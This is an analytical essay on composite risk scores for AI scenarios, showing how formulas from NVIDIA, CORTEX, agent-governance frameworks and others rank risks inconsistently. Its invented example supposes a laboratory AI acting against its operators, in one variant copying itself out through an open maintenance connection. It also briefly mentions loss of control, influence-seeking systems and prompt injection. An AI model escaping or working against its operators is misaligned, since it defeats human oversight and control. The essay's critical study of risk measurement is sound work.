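# Composite Risk Scores for AI Scenarios: What They Measure, Why They Are Not Probabilities, and How They Can Mislead

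## What a composite risk score is

A composite risk score is a single number that summarises how serious a risk looks. An analyst rates a system or situation on several factors that seem relevant to the risk, then combines the ratings using a formula. Lenders turn measures of a customer's finances into a credit score this way, and fire services turn humidity, wind strength, the dryness of the landscape and the amount of fuel on the ground into a bush fire hazard rating. In 2025 and 2026, researchers proposed several similar scores for AI systems, with factors such as how much a system does without human approval and how much harm a mistake could cause.

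Risk analysts usually call a composite risk score a risk index. The reference definition comes from IEC 31010, the International Electrotechnical Commission's catalogue of risk assessment techniques, whose 2019 text Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021) reproduces unchanged. It defines a risk index as a measure of risk that an analyst derives "using a scoring approach and ordinal scales". Ordinal values give an order (4 is worse than 3) without fixing the size of the steps. The analyst scores factors that people believe influence the size of the risk, then combines the scores with an equation that "attempts to represent the relationship between them". The equation is only an attempt because, in many fields where analysts use indices, nobody has a model that would determine it.

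*Summarizing Risk Using Risk Measures and Risk Indices* (MacKenzie, 2015) uses the term more widely, for any number, letter, word or colour that summarises a risk. Examples include the letter grades that the American Society of Civil Engineers gives to US infrastructure and the colours of the old Homeland Security terror alert. MacKenzie sorts the measures behind such indices into four families. Three of them start from a probability distribution, which lists the possible outcomes and the chance of each, and reduce it to its average or spread, to a cut-off such as the loss that a portfolio will exceed only 5% of the time, or to a figure weighted by how much the decision maker dislikes large losses. The fourth family adds or multiplies factors, and it includes composite risk scores, which an analyst can build without estimating a probability distribution.

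### The parts of a score

A factor is one property that receives a rating. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which proposes matching access to AI systems to the danger they pose, rates autonomy separately from capability because two equally capable systems can carry very different risks if one only answers questions and the other acts by itself. Its autonomy scale runs from 0 to 4. At 0, the system only responds to direct prompts. At 1, it uses tools within a single turn, with a human confirming. At 2, it carries out multi-step plans and stops at human checkpoints. At 3, it works for long periods with delegated authority over actions in the outside world. At 4, it can acquire resources, start sub-agents or change its own deployment. The proposal also rates the domain of use, because the worst outcome of the same ability is more severe in biological design or aviation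 than in a general-purpose assistant.

The rating is the value a person assigns on such a scale, and it depends heavily on how well the scale describes each level. *Recursive Governance* (2026), a framework for scoring AI agents with examples from finance, rates impact from 1 to 10 and supplies three benchmarks. An agent that only retrieves information gets a 1, one whose recommendations go to a human with real authority gets a 5, and one that can write directly to a trading system without human confirmation gets a 10. A rater deciding between 6 and 8 has to interpolate between the last two benchmarks. Under the framework, the head of the business line proposes the rating, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it.

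Weights come next. In a weighted sum, the analyst multiplies each rating by its weight before adding, so that a factor with weight 2 counts double. Leaving the weights out amounts to setting them all to 1, which is also a choice. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026), a tool for collecting evidence under the EU's code of practice for AI models, hands the choice to the user. It combines a safety score s from tests of the model with a capability measure c, by the formula

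score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user sets on the dashboard. (Here a high score is good news.) Take a made-up model with s = 80 and c = 50. At w = 0 its score is 80, at w = 0.5 it is about 63, and at w = 1 it is 50. The model and its test results stay the same throughout.

The whole formula is called the combination rule. The most common rules are a sum or average, a product, and the highest single rating, and some schemes use two at once. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for companies that build their own AI agents, rates each agent on twelve dimensions as 1 (low), 2 (medium) or 3 (high). It adds the ratings and divides by the number of dimensions that apply, so that irrelevant dimensions do not skew the result. It also records the highest rating, which the average can hide. For example, an agent with eleven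 1s and one 3 averages 14/12, or about 1.17, barely above the minimum of 1.

Most schemes then divide the range of scores into bands with labels such as "low" or "high". Organisations often tie an action to each band, such as review by a manager of a certain seniority or within a certain time, so the band usually matters more than the number to the people who run the system. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* also bands a single factor, autonomy, with levels 1 and 2 pointing to the low tier, 3 and 4 to the medium tier, and 5 to the high tier. Under *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, an autonomy rating of 3 or 4 pushes a system toward Tier 3 even if its capability results alone would put it in Tier 2.

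### An invented example

The following example is invented, and its ratings are not estimates. Three scenarios are each rated from 1 to 5, where 5 is worst, on four factors: the AI's capability, its autonomy, its access to real systems, and the weakness of the safeguards around it. In scenario A, criminals misuse an AI agent that is good at breaking into computers. In scenario B, a research system in a closed laboratory acts against its operators. In scenario C, institutions slowly come to depend on AI that they cannot check.

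| Scenario | Capability | Autonomy | Access to real systems | Weakness of safeguards | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Criminals misuse a cyber agent | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 14 | 120 |
| B. Laboratory system acts against its operators | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 15 | 100 |
| C. Institutions depend on AI they cannot check | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 13 | 108 |

All weights are equal. The sum can range from 4 to 20 and the product from 1 to 625. The sum ranks the scenarios B, A, C, while the product ranks them A, C, B, so B moves from first to last with the same ratings. A safety team with time to study only one scenario would choose the laboratory scenario (B) if it used the sum and the criminal scenario (A) if it used the product.

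### Why people build them

The most common reason to use a composite score is that there are many hazards and too few people to study them. IEC 31010 describes the risk matrix, a similar tool that combines only two ratings (likelihood and consequence), as a common way to screen risks in this situation. According to the standard, the matrix helps an organisation decide which risks to refer to senior management, and it can be used when data are limited or a detailed analysis isn't justified. *CORTEX* (2025) applies the idea to AI. It rates 29 groups of vulnerabilities for likelihood and impact, multiplies the two ratings, and adjusts the result for the context in which the system operates, giving each group a score between 0 and 1. Reviewers can then sort the groups by score and start with the highest.

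MacKenzie lists other purposes, including communicating the level of a risk, tracking how it changes, and measuring whether a countermeasure has helped. A single index rarely suits all of them. An index for the public can be coarse, but one used to detect small monthly improvements needs a fine scale.

People also turn to scores when there is no track record. No insurer has claims data on scenario B, for example. MacKenzie notes that factor-based measures are popular partly because experts can usually assess the factors easily, while estimating a probability distribution is hard. Analysts can still assign probabilities without a track record, however. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, points out that they can break an event that has never occurred into the events that would have to come together, then use expert judgement, tests and data from similar systems for each.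 Engineers did this for the first nuclear power plants, drawing on experience with the reactors in US Navy submarines.

The Standards Malaysia text goes further. It advises that when the underlying system is poorly understood, a qualitative description is usually better than an index, because numbers imply an accuracy that ordinal scales cannot deliver. Much current practice goes against this advice. Novel AI scenarios are among the most poorly understood risks, so by that advice a careful written description of scenario B would often serve a decision maker better than the number 15.

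The best argument for building a score anyway is that it helps experts find where they disagree. Two experts who both call a scenario "serious" may mean entirely different things, and they can find the differences by filling in a table. If one gives the laboratory's safeguards a 4 and the other a 2, they have something specific to argue about. *CORTEX* allows the same scrutiny by publishing a justification for each of its adjustments for context: 0.70 because the system faces the public and has moderate demographic exposure, and 0.75 because the maturity of governance is low. A reader who thinks 0.75 is too harsh can put in another value and recompute. This benefit is lost when the total is presented without the table. As MacKenzie observes, passing the factors through a formula makes the result appear objective, and a reader who receives only "0.54" on a slide can't see the judgements that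 went into it.

### Probability, expected loss and plausibility

Readers easily take a composite score for something else, and the confusion matters because the neighbouring quantities support conclusions that a score does not. A score statement looks like this: *scenario A scores 14 out of 20.*

A probability, again with invented figures, would be *a 4% chance that during 2027 criminals using an AI agent will shut down at least one hospital in a given country for more than a day*. It specifies an event, a period and a population. The Standards Malaysia text requires all three for any statement of likelihood and gives an example of the ambiguity that results without them. "The chance of a supplier failing to deliver is 5%" could refer to 5% of suppliers or 5% of projects. It also leaves out the period, though the chance of a failure might be 1% over two months and 3% over six. When all three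 are specified, events can count for or against the forecast. One shutdown would not settle whether 4% was right, but an observer can check the calibration of many such forecasts by seeing, roughly, whether about one in ten of the events given a 10% chance happened. No hospital events in 2027 could show in this way that a composite score of 14 was too high.

An expected loss multiplies the probability of a harm by its size, so a 4% chance of a 50 million dollar loss is an expected loss of 2 million dollars for the year. Because the result is in dollars, it can be compared with the price of a defence. If a defence costs 1 million dollars and would remove the danger entirely, someone who cares only about average losses should buy it. The 14 has no unit, so it can't be used to set a budget, and the standard lists using index values in cost/benefit analysis as a misuse. Scores and expected losses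 are easy to confuse because many scores contain a factor called "likelihood". In one row of the *CORTEX* results, likelihood is 1, impact is 3 and their product is 3. The calculation has the form of an expected loss, but both factors are positions on rating scales, so the product has no unit.

Expected loss can hide the difference between a moderate loss and a rare but much larger one, and a composite score does not fix this. A 4% chance of losing 50 million dollars and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 2 billion have the same expected loss, yet the second loss might bankrupt a hospital group that could survive the first. Paté-Cornell calls expected loss an insufficient definition of risk because a cautious decision maker puts extra weight on the extremes. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, avoided the problem by defining risk as a whole "set of triplets",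 each containing a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences, rather than reducing it to a single number.

The third lookalike is a ranking by plausibility, such as *C is the easiest of the three to believe, then A, then B.* Planners write scenarios, which are descriptions of a course of events, to think through consequences, often over decades. They require a scenario to be credible but not necessarily likely. Shell's planners kept probabilities out of their scenarios in the 1970s and 1980s because they argued that probabilities require a complete list of mutually exclusive outcomes, which nobody can write for the distant future. Other planners do assign probabilities. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* traces how the choice between the two came to divide schools of scenario planning and argues for combining them in more ways than those schools have allowed.

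In practice, people have trouble distinguishing plausibility from probability. *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants in a scenario exercise had to name values that were extreme but "still probable", or extreme but "still plausible". The two instructions produced similar values. Derbyshire argues that people judge plausibility from what has happened before and the possibilities they already know, and that they judge probability the same way.

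A change to a scenario can make it more believable but less probable. Suppose someone rewrites scenario B so that the system copies itself out through a maintenance connection that a tired engineer forgot to close. Many readers will find the new version more believable because they can picture it. It is also less probable than the original, which covered every way the system might act against its operators, including this one. The score could stay the same because none of the four factors measures how believable the story is. B has the highest sum of the three scenarios even though its rating for access to real systems is the lowest on the scale.

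## How scores for AI risk are built, and what each one measures

The invented example rates capability, autonomy, access and safeguards without defining them. Anyone who wants to use a score has to define its terms in writing, and people who have done this for AI have chosen very different definitions. NVIDIA and *CORTEX* both call their result risk, but NVIDIA rates a possible failure partly by how suddenly it begins, while *CORTEX* rates it partly by how many similar incidents people have reported.

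### Sorting products at the design stage

NVIDIA, the chip company, also releases AI models, and it assesses them in two stages. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) describes both stages in a version that applies from August 2025. In the preliminary assessment, while a product is still being designed, NVIDIA rates the model from 1 to 5 on three criteria.

- **Intended use.** Retail and entertainment count as 1, education and financial services as 2, healthcare and transport as 3, and defence as 4. There is no entry at 5.
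- **Capabilities.** Object detection counts as 1, text generation as 2, molecule discovery as 3, biometric identification as 4, and a "wide variety of undefined capabilities" as 5.
- **Autonomy.** A model that only answers requests through an interface counts as 1, and an agent that acts without user approval counts as 5.

The model's category is the highest of its three ratings. An object detector (1) that finds surgical instruments in a hospital (3) and only returns its results through an interface (1) is therefore in category 3, although its average rating is only 1.67. The drawback of using the highest rating is that the category doesn't show the other two, so a product rated 3, 3 and 3 is in the same category as one rated 3, 1 and 1.

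The category determines what approval and documentation a product needs. A category 5 product needs a detailed assessment and approval from an independent committee, and a category 4 product needs approval from a business unit leader. For category 3, engineers document their safeguards and test results, and someone reviews them periodically. For categories 1 and 2, they document only the test results.

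Ordinary safeguards do not lower the category. In an example from Simkin and colleagues, an automated vehicle's vision module stays at category 3 even with perfect vision and backup systems. Restricting a product's uses does lower the category. A category 5 model can drop to 4 if NVIDIA tests it in a well-defined setting and then technically confines it to that setting. The category therefore measures how much could go wrong in a product's setting, and readers can infer little from it about how much danger remains once safeguards are in place.

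Simkin and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple method has reliability problems, but they believe it is still a better guide to risk than a compute threshold, which sorts models by how much computation was used to train them. That is plausible for a hospital product, but the method would miss some slower dangers. Scenario C, in which institutions come to depend on AI they can't check, could begin with a text generator (2) that a bank (2) uses through a plain interface (1). That product is in category 2, so no senior manager would have to look at it.

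### Scoring a single hazard

The detailed assessment breaks a product down into hazards, meaning particular ways it could cause harm, and gives each a score from 1 to 64:

risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

| Factor | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Frequency | High probability 4, medium 3, low 2, very low 1 |
| Duration | Permanent 2, intermittent 1, transient 0.5 |
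| Speed of onset | Instantaneous 2, rapid 1, gradual or cumulative 0.5 |
| Detectability | Latent fault 2, hard to detect 1, easily detected 0.5 |
| Predictability | Random 2, uniform 1, localized 0.5 |

Simkin and colleagues call the first bracket severity and the second observability. The scale doesn't define "high" or "low" probability with percentages or time periods, so two engineers could use the same word for quite different chances.

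The document's template has a sample hazard, a hostile prompt that makes a model produce disinformation, but leaves out the five ratings, so the ones here are invented. Suppose the hazard has a high probability (4), is intermittent (1) and instantaneous (2), and comes from a latent fault (2) that occurs at random (2). Its score is 4 × (1 + 2) × (2 + 2) = 48.

The template then lists three controls. Blocking toxic prompts reduces the frequency, limiting the rate of requests slows the onset, and a hidden watermark makes the output easier to detect. If these bring the frequency down to 1, the speed of onset to 1 and the detectability to 0.5, the new score is 1 × (1 + 1) × (0.5 + 2) = 5. The template also shows 5 as the remaining risk.

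For the risk before the controls, however, the template shows 49, which the formula can't produce. This can be worked out from the published scale, though NVIDIA's document doesn't include the arithmetic. Each bracket adds two ratings of 0.5, 1 or 2, so it can only equal 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3 or 4. The highest possible score is 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, and the next highest is 48. The 49 may just be a placeholder, but a reader who sees it in a column headed "Risk Analysis" would assume somebody had calculated it. The scale is also much coarser than a range of 1 to 64 suggests. Only 40 different scores are possible, and just four of them (36, 40, 48 and 64) are above 32.

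More seriously, none of the five factors measures how many people a hazard harms or how badly. "Severity" covers only how long the hazard lasts and how quickly it starts. Suppose a photo app often deletes a user's album without warning. With a high probability (4), a permanent (2) and instantaneous (2) effect, easy detection (0.5) and random occurrence (2), the hazard scores 4 × 4 × 2.5 = 40. Scenario C might get a medium probability (3), a permanent (2) but gradual (0.5) effect, difficult detection (1) and uniform occurrence (1), for a score of 3 × 2.5 × 2 = 15. These ratings are invented but follow the scale, and they rank deleted photos well above institutions losing the ability to check their own decisions.

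Simkin and colleagues defend the method by arguing that people perceive risk differently, so the exact size of any one score offers little insight. They consider the relative level of perceived risk across models and types of risk far more valuable, because engineers can use it to weigh one kind of harm against another when they choose safeguards. This defence is reasonable when an engineer compares the same hazard before and after a control, since it could harm the same people in both cases. The formula is useful there because the engineer has to name the property that each control is meant to change. The defence is much weaker for comparisons between types of risk, where the missing measure of harm matters most.

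### Adding the setting to the hazard

*CORTEX* rates both the likelihood and the impact of 29 vulnerability groups, which are kinds of failure such as leaks of personal data or the poisoning of training data. It bases likelihood on a group's rank in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and gives a 5 to groups in the top quarter. It bases impact on the kind of harm, with a 5 for physical injury or leaked personal data and a 3 for problems such as false outputs.

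The framework multiplies these two ratings and converts the product to U = 1 − e^(−k × L × I), where L and I are likelihood and impact rescaled to 0–1, and k sets the steepness of the curve. It then takes a weighted sum of U and five ratings of the setting. For a public chat assistant, with k = 3, the terms are as follows.

| Term | Weight | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| U, from likelihood and impact | 0.35 | 0 to 0.950 | 0 to 0.333 |
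| Social sensitivity of the context | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.105 |
| Governance | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.113 |
| Technical exposure | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| Exposure of the deployment | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.070 |
| Risk left after safeguards | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 |

Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the system reads, has a likelihood of 5 and an impact of 4. Its U is 0.909, which contributes 0.318 to the score. The five ratings of the setting add 0.438, for a total of 0.756. *CORTEX* labels scores from 0.70 to 0.84 "high" and scores of 0.85 or more "critical".

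Those five ratings are identical for all 29 groups, so they add the same 0.438 to every score. Within this deployment, the full formula therefore ranks the groups exactly as likelihood times impact would. The extra terms do affect the labels, though. A group in a chat assistant can only score between 0.438 and 0.770, so it can't be labeled "minimal" or "critical", whatever the incident record contains.

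Two groups, excessive trust caused by interface design and abuse of feedback loops, score 0.438 despite having a likelihood of 0. The database had 2 incidents for one and 3 for the other, so a likelihood of 0 means that the failure ranks low among reported incidents, not that it never happens. Reporting depends on what journalists and users notice, and people may rarely notice that they trusted a system too much.

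The curve also flattens as it rises, which pushes the scores of the most serious combinations closer together. Moving from a product of 0 to 5 raises U by 0.451, but moving from 20 to 25 raises it by only 0.041. *CORTEX* claims the opposite, that the curve makes the most serious combinations escalate disproportionately. A team that relied on this description would expect the worst combinations to stand out more than they do.

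The governance rating has a similar problem. The chat assistant gets 0.75 for low maturity, yet the paper's table recommends 0.85 to 1.00 for organisations with externally audited management of their AI systems. Higher values raise the risk score, so a company that went from 0.75 to 0.95 by getting its processes audited would add 0.03 to every vulnerability's score. The rating seems to mix how strictly the law regulates a system, which is a sign of high stakes, with how well the company controls it, which should reduce the danger.

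In comparisons between deployments, the setting can affect a score more than the failure itself does. With the values that *CORTEX* recommends for facial recognition in public surveillance, the five terms for the setting add up to 0.595, so a group with a likelihood of 0 would still score 0.595. The chat assistant gets the same score for reinforcement misalignment, in which a system learns to pursue the wrong goal, with a likelihood of 1 and the maximum impact of 5. People may have good reasons to worry more about surveillance than about chatbots, but a reader who saw only the two scores could not tell that one came entirely from the setting.

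*CORTEX* also runs a Monte Carlo simulation, which recalculates the score many times with randomly varied inputs. In its demonstration, likelihood and impact vary by up to 10% either way, and the five ratings of the setting vary around their stated values with standard deviations (a measure of typical spread) of 0.02 to 0.05. Across 1,000 recalculations for discriminatory outcomes, the median score is 0.769, the standard deviation is 0.011, and 90% of the scores are below 0.783.

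The narrow spread in the simulation mainly reflects the assumption that raters would almost agree, so it is not strong evidence that the score is reliable. The assumed variation in the five ratings of the setting is enough on its own, after weighting, to produce a standard deviation of about 0.010. The simulation never varies the weights, the shape of the curve or the choice of factors, which are the parts most open to doubt. For example, the paper allows users to tune k, and changing it from 3 to 1 lowers the score for prompt injection from 0.756 to 0.630, from "high" to "moderate". That drop is about ten times the spread in the simulation.

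### Scoring what an agent is able to do

NVIDIA and *CORTEX* both score ways in which a product can fail. *Recursive Governance*, the framework for AI agents in finance, scores the agent. As well as the impact rating I, from 1 to 10, *Recursive Governance* uses an autonomy rating A and a tool score T. An agent has an autonomy of 1 if a person approves every action, 3 if a person reviews its logs once a day, and 5 if nobody reviews individual actions. The score is

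R = 0.6 × I × A + 0.4 × T

The tool score adds up points for each tool the agent can use, to a maximum of 20. A tool that only reads internal data adds 0.5, and one that reads external data adds 1. A tool that can write something reversible, such as a draft, adds 2.5, and one with irreversible effects, such as executing a trade, adds 5. An agent that coordinates trades, with I = 10, A = 5 and T = 13, scores 30 + 5.2 = 35.2 out of a possible 38.

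An agent that scores 28.5 or higher is in Tier 1, and one that scores at least 15.2 but below 28.5 is in Tier 2. The tier determines how much testing the agent needs. A Tier 1 agent must pass tests that use hostile prompts and supply at least 500 samples of its reasoning for later comparison, while a Tier 3 agent only needs checks on its outputs.

The cap on the tool score keeps an agent from scoring high just because it has many low-risk tools. The framework's example is an agent that indexes documents, with an impact of 2, an autonomy of 1, and 60 tools that only read internal data. A simpler formula that adds I × A to the tool weights would give it 2 + 30 = 32, close to the score of a far more dangerous agent. With the cap and the weights, it scores 9.2 and stays in Tier 3.

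*Recursive Governance* goes further in its abstract, where it claims to prove that the breadth of an agent's tools can never raise its tier. The argument in the body supports only the narrower conclusion that tools alone contribute at most 8 points, which is not enough to reach Tier 2. Tools can still raise the tier of an agent that already has points from other terms. For example, an agent with I = 7 and A = 3 scores 12.6 without tools, which puts it in Tier 3. Fourteen read-only internal tools add 2.8 points and bring it to 15.4, in Tier 2. In the framework's own inventory of 17 simulated agents, seven would drop a tier if the tool term were removed and the cut-offs stayed the same.

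R measures the harm that an agent's design makes possible. Impact is defined as the maximum potential harm, and autonomy and tools describe how freely the agent could cause it. R includes no estimate of how likely the agent is to fail, which suits its main use, because a bank should test a trading agent thoroughly before it knows how often the agent goes wrong. The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and the cap of 20 are design choices, and according to the paper, a real deployment would have to calibrate the cap on operational data.

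Agents often depend on one another, so the framework also has a second score that changes as the agents run. It adds 15 points for each failed upstream agent and 5 for each upstream agent that the system has blocked. In the simulation, the trading agent's failure raises a report formatter's score from 4.8 to 29.8, above the Tier 1 cut-off.

The framework blocks every agent that depends, directly or through others, on one that has failed, and doesn't use this second score to decide which agents to stop. A cut-off on the score could have shut down the most important agents when nothing had gone wrong, because they start with high scores. *Recursive Governance* also argues that the penalties of 15 and 5 are calibration choices and shouldn't silently determine which agents go into quarantine. That is a sensible limit for other composite scores too, and it applies to the cut-offs that *Recursive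 Governance* itself uses to assign tiers.

### Equations that nobody calculates

Some of the best-known formulas for AI risk have no scales or numbers. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, an early guide to analysing existential risks from AI, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) expressed risk as hazard × exposure × vulnerability. A hazard is a source of danger, exposure is how much people or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. At a chemical plant, using a less dangerous chemical reduces the hazard, building far from towns reduces exposure, and wearing protective clothing reduces vulnerability.

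Hendrycks and Mazeika called the equation notional, explained that the "×" only indicates interaction, and did not intend readers to put in ratings and multiply them. They used the equation to organise a field of research. Making models robust against attacks reduces vulnerability, monitoring them reduces exposure, and alignment research, which tries to give AI systems the goals their designers intend, reduces the hazard. Hendrycks and Mazeika treated probability as a separate step, in which an analyst could combine the risks from different hazards by weighting each with the hazard's probability.

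They also proposed dividing by people's ability to cope with an accident. They wrote that this ability might be zero if humanity lost control of a powerful AI system, and concluded that the equation shows the risk of such events to be limitlessly great. This treats a notional equation as real arithmetic. Every danger that leaves no ability to cope gets the same infinite risk, whether it is likely or almost impossible, so the equation can't help anyone decide which of these dangers to work on. The underlying point, that permanent losses deserve special weight, doesn't depend on the division.

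National security analysts use a similar set of three terms. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a May 2026 briefing for policymakers, describes risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat is who acts and why, vulnerability is where systems are open to failure or misuse, and consequence is how large the harm is and how long it lasts. The federation used the same framework in *Converging Risks*, a longer report with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology.

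The briefing uses the three terms to sort its recommendations, some of which reduce the threat while others reduce vulnerability or consequence. It gives no scales and does not multiply the terms. In its example of cyber attacks, AI strengthens the threat by making skilled attacks cheaper and increases vulnerability by letting attackers deceive many people at once. The terms fit scenario A well, since it involves criminals misusing an agent, but threat is hard to apply to scenario C. The definition of threat concerns the intentions and capabilities of actors such as governments and terrorist groups, and nobody in scenario C intends any harm. An analyst who rated the three terms and multiplied the ratings would have to invent a threat rating for C or leave it out. Multiplying the ratings has other faults even when all three terms apply.

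### Different routes to harm

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) start with factors much like those in the invented example: capability, autonomy, external access and the weakness of safeguards. They add persistence, strategic competence, how far a system's behaviour departs from what its operators intended, and the severity of human misuse. Rating each factor from 0 to 1 would be easy, but they point out that this would not put the factors on a common empirical scale, make them interchangeable or show how much weight each deserves.

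They also reject using one formula for all dangers. They describe four routes to catastrophe, each with its own list of factors. The list for autonomous systems includes capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence, misalignment and weak safeguards. The list for misuse has only capability, access, the severity of the misuse and weak safeguards, because a person can do great harm with a system that does little by itself. The other two routes are failures in organisations and competition between developers. They deliberately leave the function for each route unspecified, so the lists give factors to investigate but no formula for calculating a result.

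They object to multiplying all the factors mainly because a single zero makes the whole product zero. That would be right only if every factor were necessary for harm, and they give counterexamples. A single action can have lasting effects even if the system then stops running, so persistence isn't always necessary. A failure can happen without clever strategy. And a system with no direct access to outside tools can still influence the world through people who act on its advice.

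The last counterexample applies to scenario B, in which a system acts against its operators in a closed laboratory. B has the lowest product of the three scenarios because its access rating is only 1. If the scale started at 0 and the laboratory received a 0, the product would also be 0, however capable the system was and however weak the safeguards. But researchers in the laboratory read what the system writes, and some will presumably follow its suggestions. A rater could fairly answer that this counts as access and raise the rating, but would then have to know every channel of influence in advance.

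Sienicki and Sienicki offer one formula that could produce numbers. It adds the factors and their interactions, then passes the total through an S-shaped curve that always gives a result between 0 and 1. They use it only to illustrate how several small changes might combine into a steep rise in danger. The results would look like probabilities, but nobody has calibrated the coefficients, and Sienicki and Sienicki state that their scores have no calibrated link to the probability of a catastrophe.

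They keep probabilities in a separate calculation. In their notation, the probability of a permanent disaster for humanity is

p_cat × (1 − Q) + the probability of reaching such an outcome without a catastrophe

where p_cat is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe involving AI, and Q is the probability of avoiding every permanent disaster if that catastrophe happens. The second part covers developments like an extreme version of scenario C, in which people gradually and permanently lose influence without any sudden collapse. Sienicki and Sienicki put no numbers into this equation either. It follows from the rules of probability, so it is true whatever the numbers are, but for the same reason it can't tell anyone how large the risk is.

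Their approach gives a decision maker less guidance than a ranked list. A team with time to study only one scenario still has to choose, and an unfilled function won't help it do so. But the approach has the advantage of stopping the team from comparing scenarios on factors that matter for only some of them. Autonomy, for example, is central to scenario B but may hardly matter in scenario C, where the damage comes from people's dependence on a system. The invented table still rates both scenarios on autonomy and gives that rating the same weight in each.

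### Surveys, company scorecards and the EU's formats

An earlier study of AI scenarios, *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence and the Question of Control* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2023), took its ratings from a survey of specialists in the public and private sectors, who judged the likelihood and impact of different features of future AI. The respondents were more uncertain about a single powerful agent than about a world with many interacting systems, and they were especially concerned about alignment failures and systems that seek influence. Such surveys measure what experts believed when they answered. They can show where the experts disagree, but averaging the answers does not measure how often such things happen.

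Other scores rate AI companies' safety practices, though they are easily misread as measures of risk. SaferAI, a French non-profit, has published criteria for judging how well developers identify, analyse and reduce the risks of their models. The Future of Life Institute draws on these criteria in its AI Safety Index, which gives companies letter grades. The evidence comes largely from what companies publish, so a high grade mainly reflects a clear and credible safety process.

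A good grade doesn't mean that a company's models are less dangerous than anyone else's. A frontier developer could have the industry's best safety process and still present the greatest risk, because its models are the most capable. A small company that builds a harmless translation tool could get a poor grade only because it has published nothing. To estimate the danger, a reader would also need to know what each company's models can do, who can use them, and whether the published safeguards work.

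The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) allows most of these formats. The code is voluntary and helps developers show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter calls for developers of the most advanced models to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk, meaning a risk that could affect the public or the market on a large scale. They may express the estimate as a risk score, a risk matrix, a probability distribution or another adequate format, and it can be quantitative, qualitative or something in between.

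The Code's examples of risk estimates range from a single word such as "moderate" to a matrix that pairs a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros. This flexibility is understandable, since for many AI risks nobody could defend a narrow range of percentages. But two developers can follow the Code and produce estimates that can't be compared. One might report a "moderate" risk and another a 1% to 5% chance of 10 to 50 million euros in damage over a year. Only the second estimate could be checked against what later happens.

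## What arithmetic on ratings can mean

Nearly all the scores described so far add or multiply ratings. Whether the result means anything depends on what the ratings record. If a 4 for autonomy only means "worse than a 3", the final ranking can depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers for the levels.

### Four kinds of scale

In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years debating whether anyone could measure a sensation such as loudness. Its members couldn't agree on what measurement was. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the Harvard psychologist Stevens (1946) replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which assign numbers by different rules. He described four kinds of scale, which differ in how freely the numbers can be changed without losing information.

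| Scale | What the numbers record | Changes that lose nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which things are the same | Swapping any labels | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Order | Any new labels in the same order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Order and the size of differences | Multiplying by a positive constant, adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Order, differences and ratios | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length |

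Stevens judged a statistic by whether it stays valid under every change that the scale permits. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains the reasoning with lengths. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so people should use only statistics that don't depend on the choice of unit. The claim that one plank is twice as long as another meets this test, because it is true in both units. Calling a 20°C day twice as warm as a 10°C day does not, because the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F.

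On an ordinal scale, any five increasing numbers can replace 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A conclusion drawn from ordinal ratings is therefore meaningful in this sense only if it holds for every such set of numbers.

### New labels for the three scenarios

The ratings in the invented example are ordinal, since nothing fixes the size of the steps between levels. One alternative to the usual 1 to 5 is to label the five levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) includes both numberings in a table of common choices. Here are the products under both numberings.

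| Scenario | Old ratings | Old product | New labels | New product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Criminals misuse a cyber agent | 4, 2, 5, 3 | 120 | 8, 2, 16, 4 | 1,024 |
| B. Laboratory system acts against its operators | 5, 5, 1, 4 | 100 | 16, 16, 1, 8 | 2,048 |
| C. Institutions depend on AI they cannot check | 3, 3, 3, 4 | 108 | 4, 4, 4, 8 | 512 |

Scenario B moves from last to first, although nobody changed a judgement about it.

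Each new label is 2 raised to the old rating minus 1, so a rating of 1 becomes 2⁰ and a rating of 5 becomes 2⁴. Multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents, so A's new product is 2³ × 2¹ × 2⁴ × 2² = 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Because there are four factors, the total exponent is always the old sum minus 4. The new product therefore ranks the scenarios as the old sum did, in the order B, A, C.

This also explains much of the disagreement between the sum and the product in the original table. When ordinary 1 to 5 ratings are multiplied, raising one from 1 to 2 doubles the product, while raising it from 4 to 5 increases the product by only a quarter. B does badly on the product because its access rating is 1, where a one-step change has the most effect. Raising that rating to 2 would double B's product to 200 and put it first.

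Adding the ratings has the same problem. Suppose the third level of each factor is much worse than the second, and someone labels the levels 1, 2, 6, 7 and 8 to reflect this. The sums become 23 for A, 24 for B and 25 for C, so C moves from last to first.

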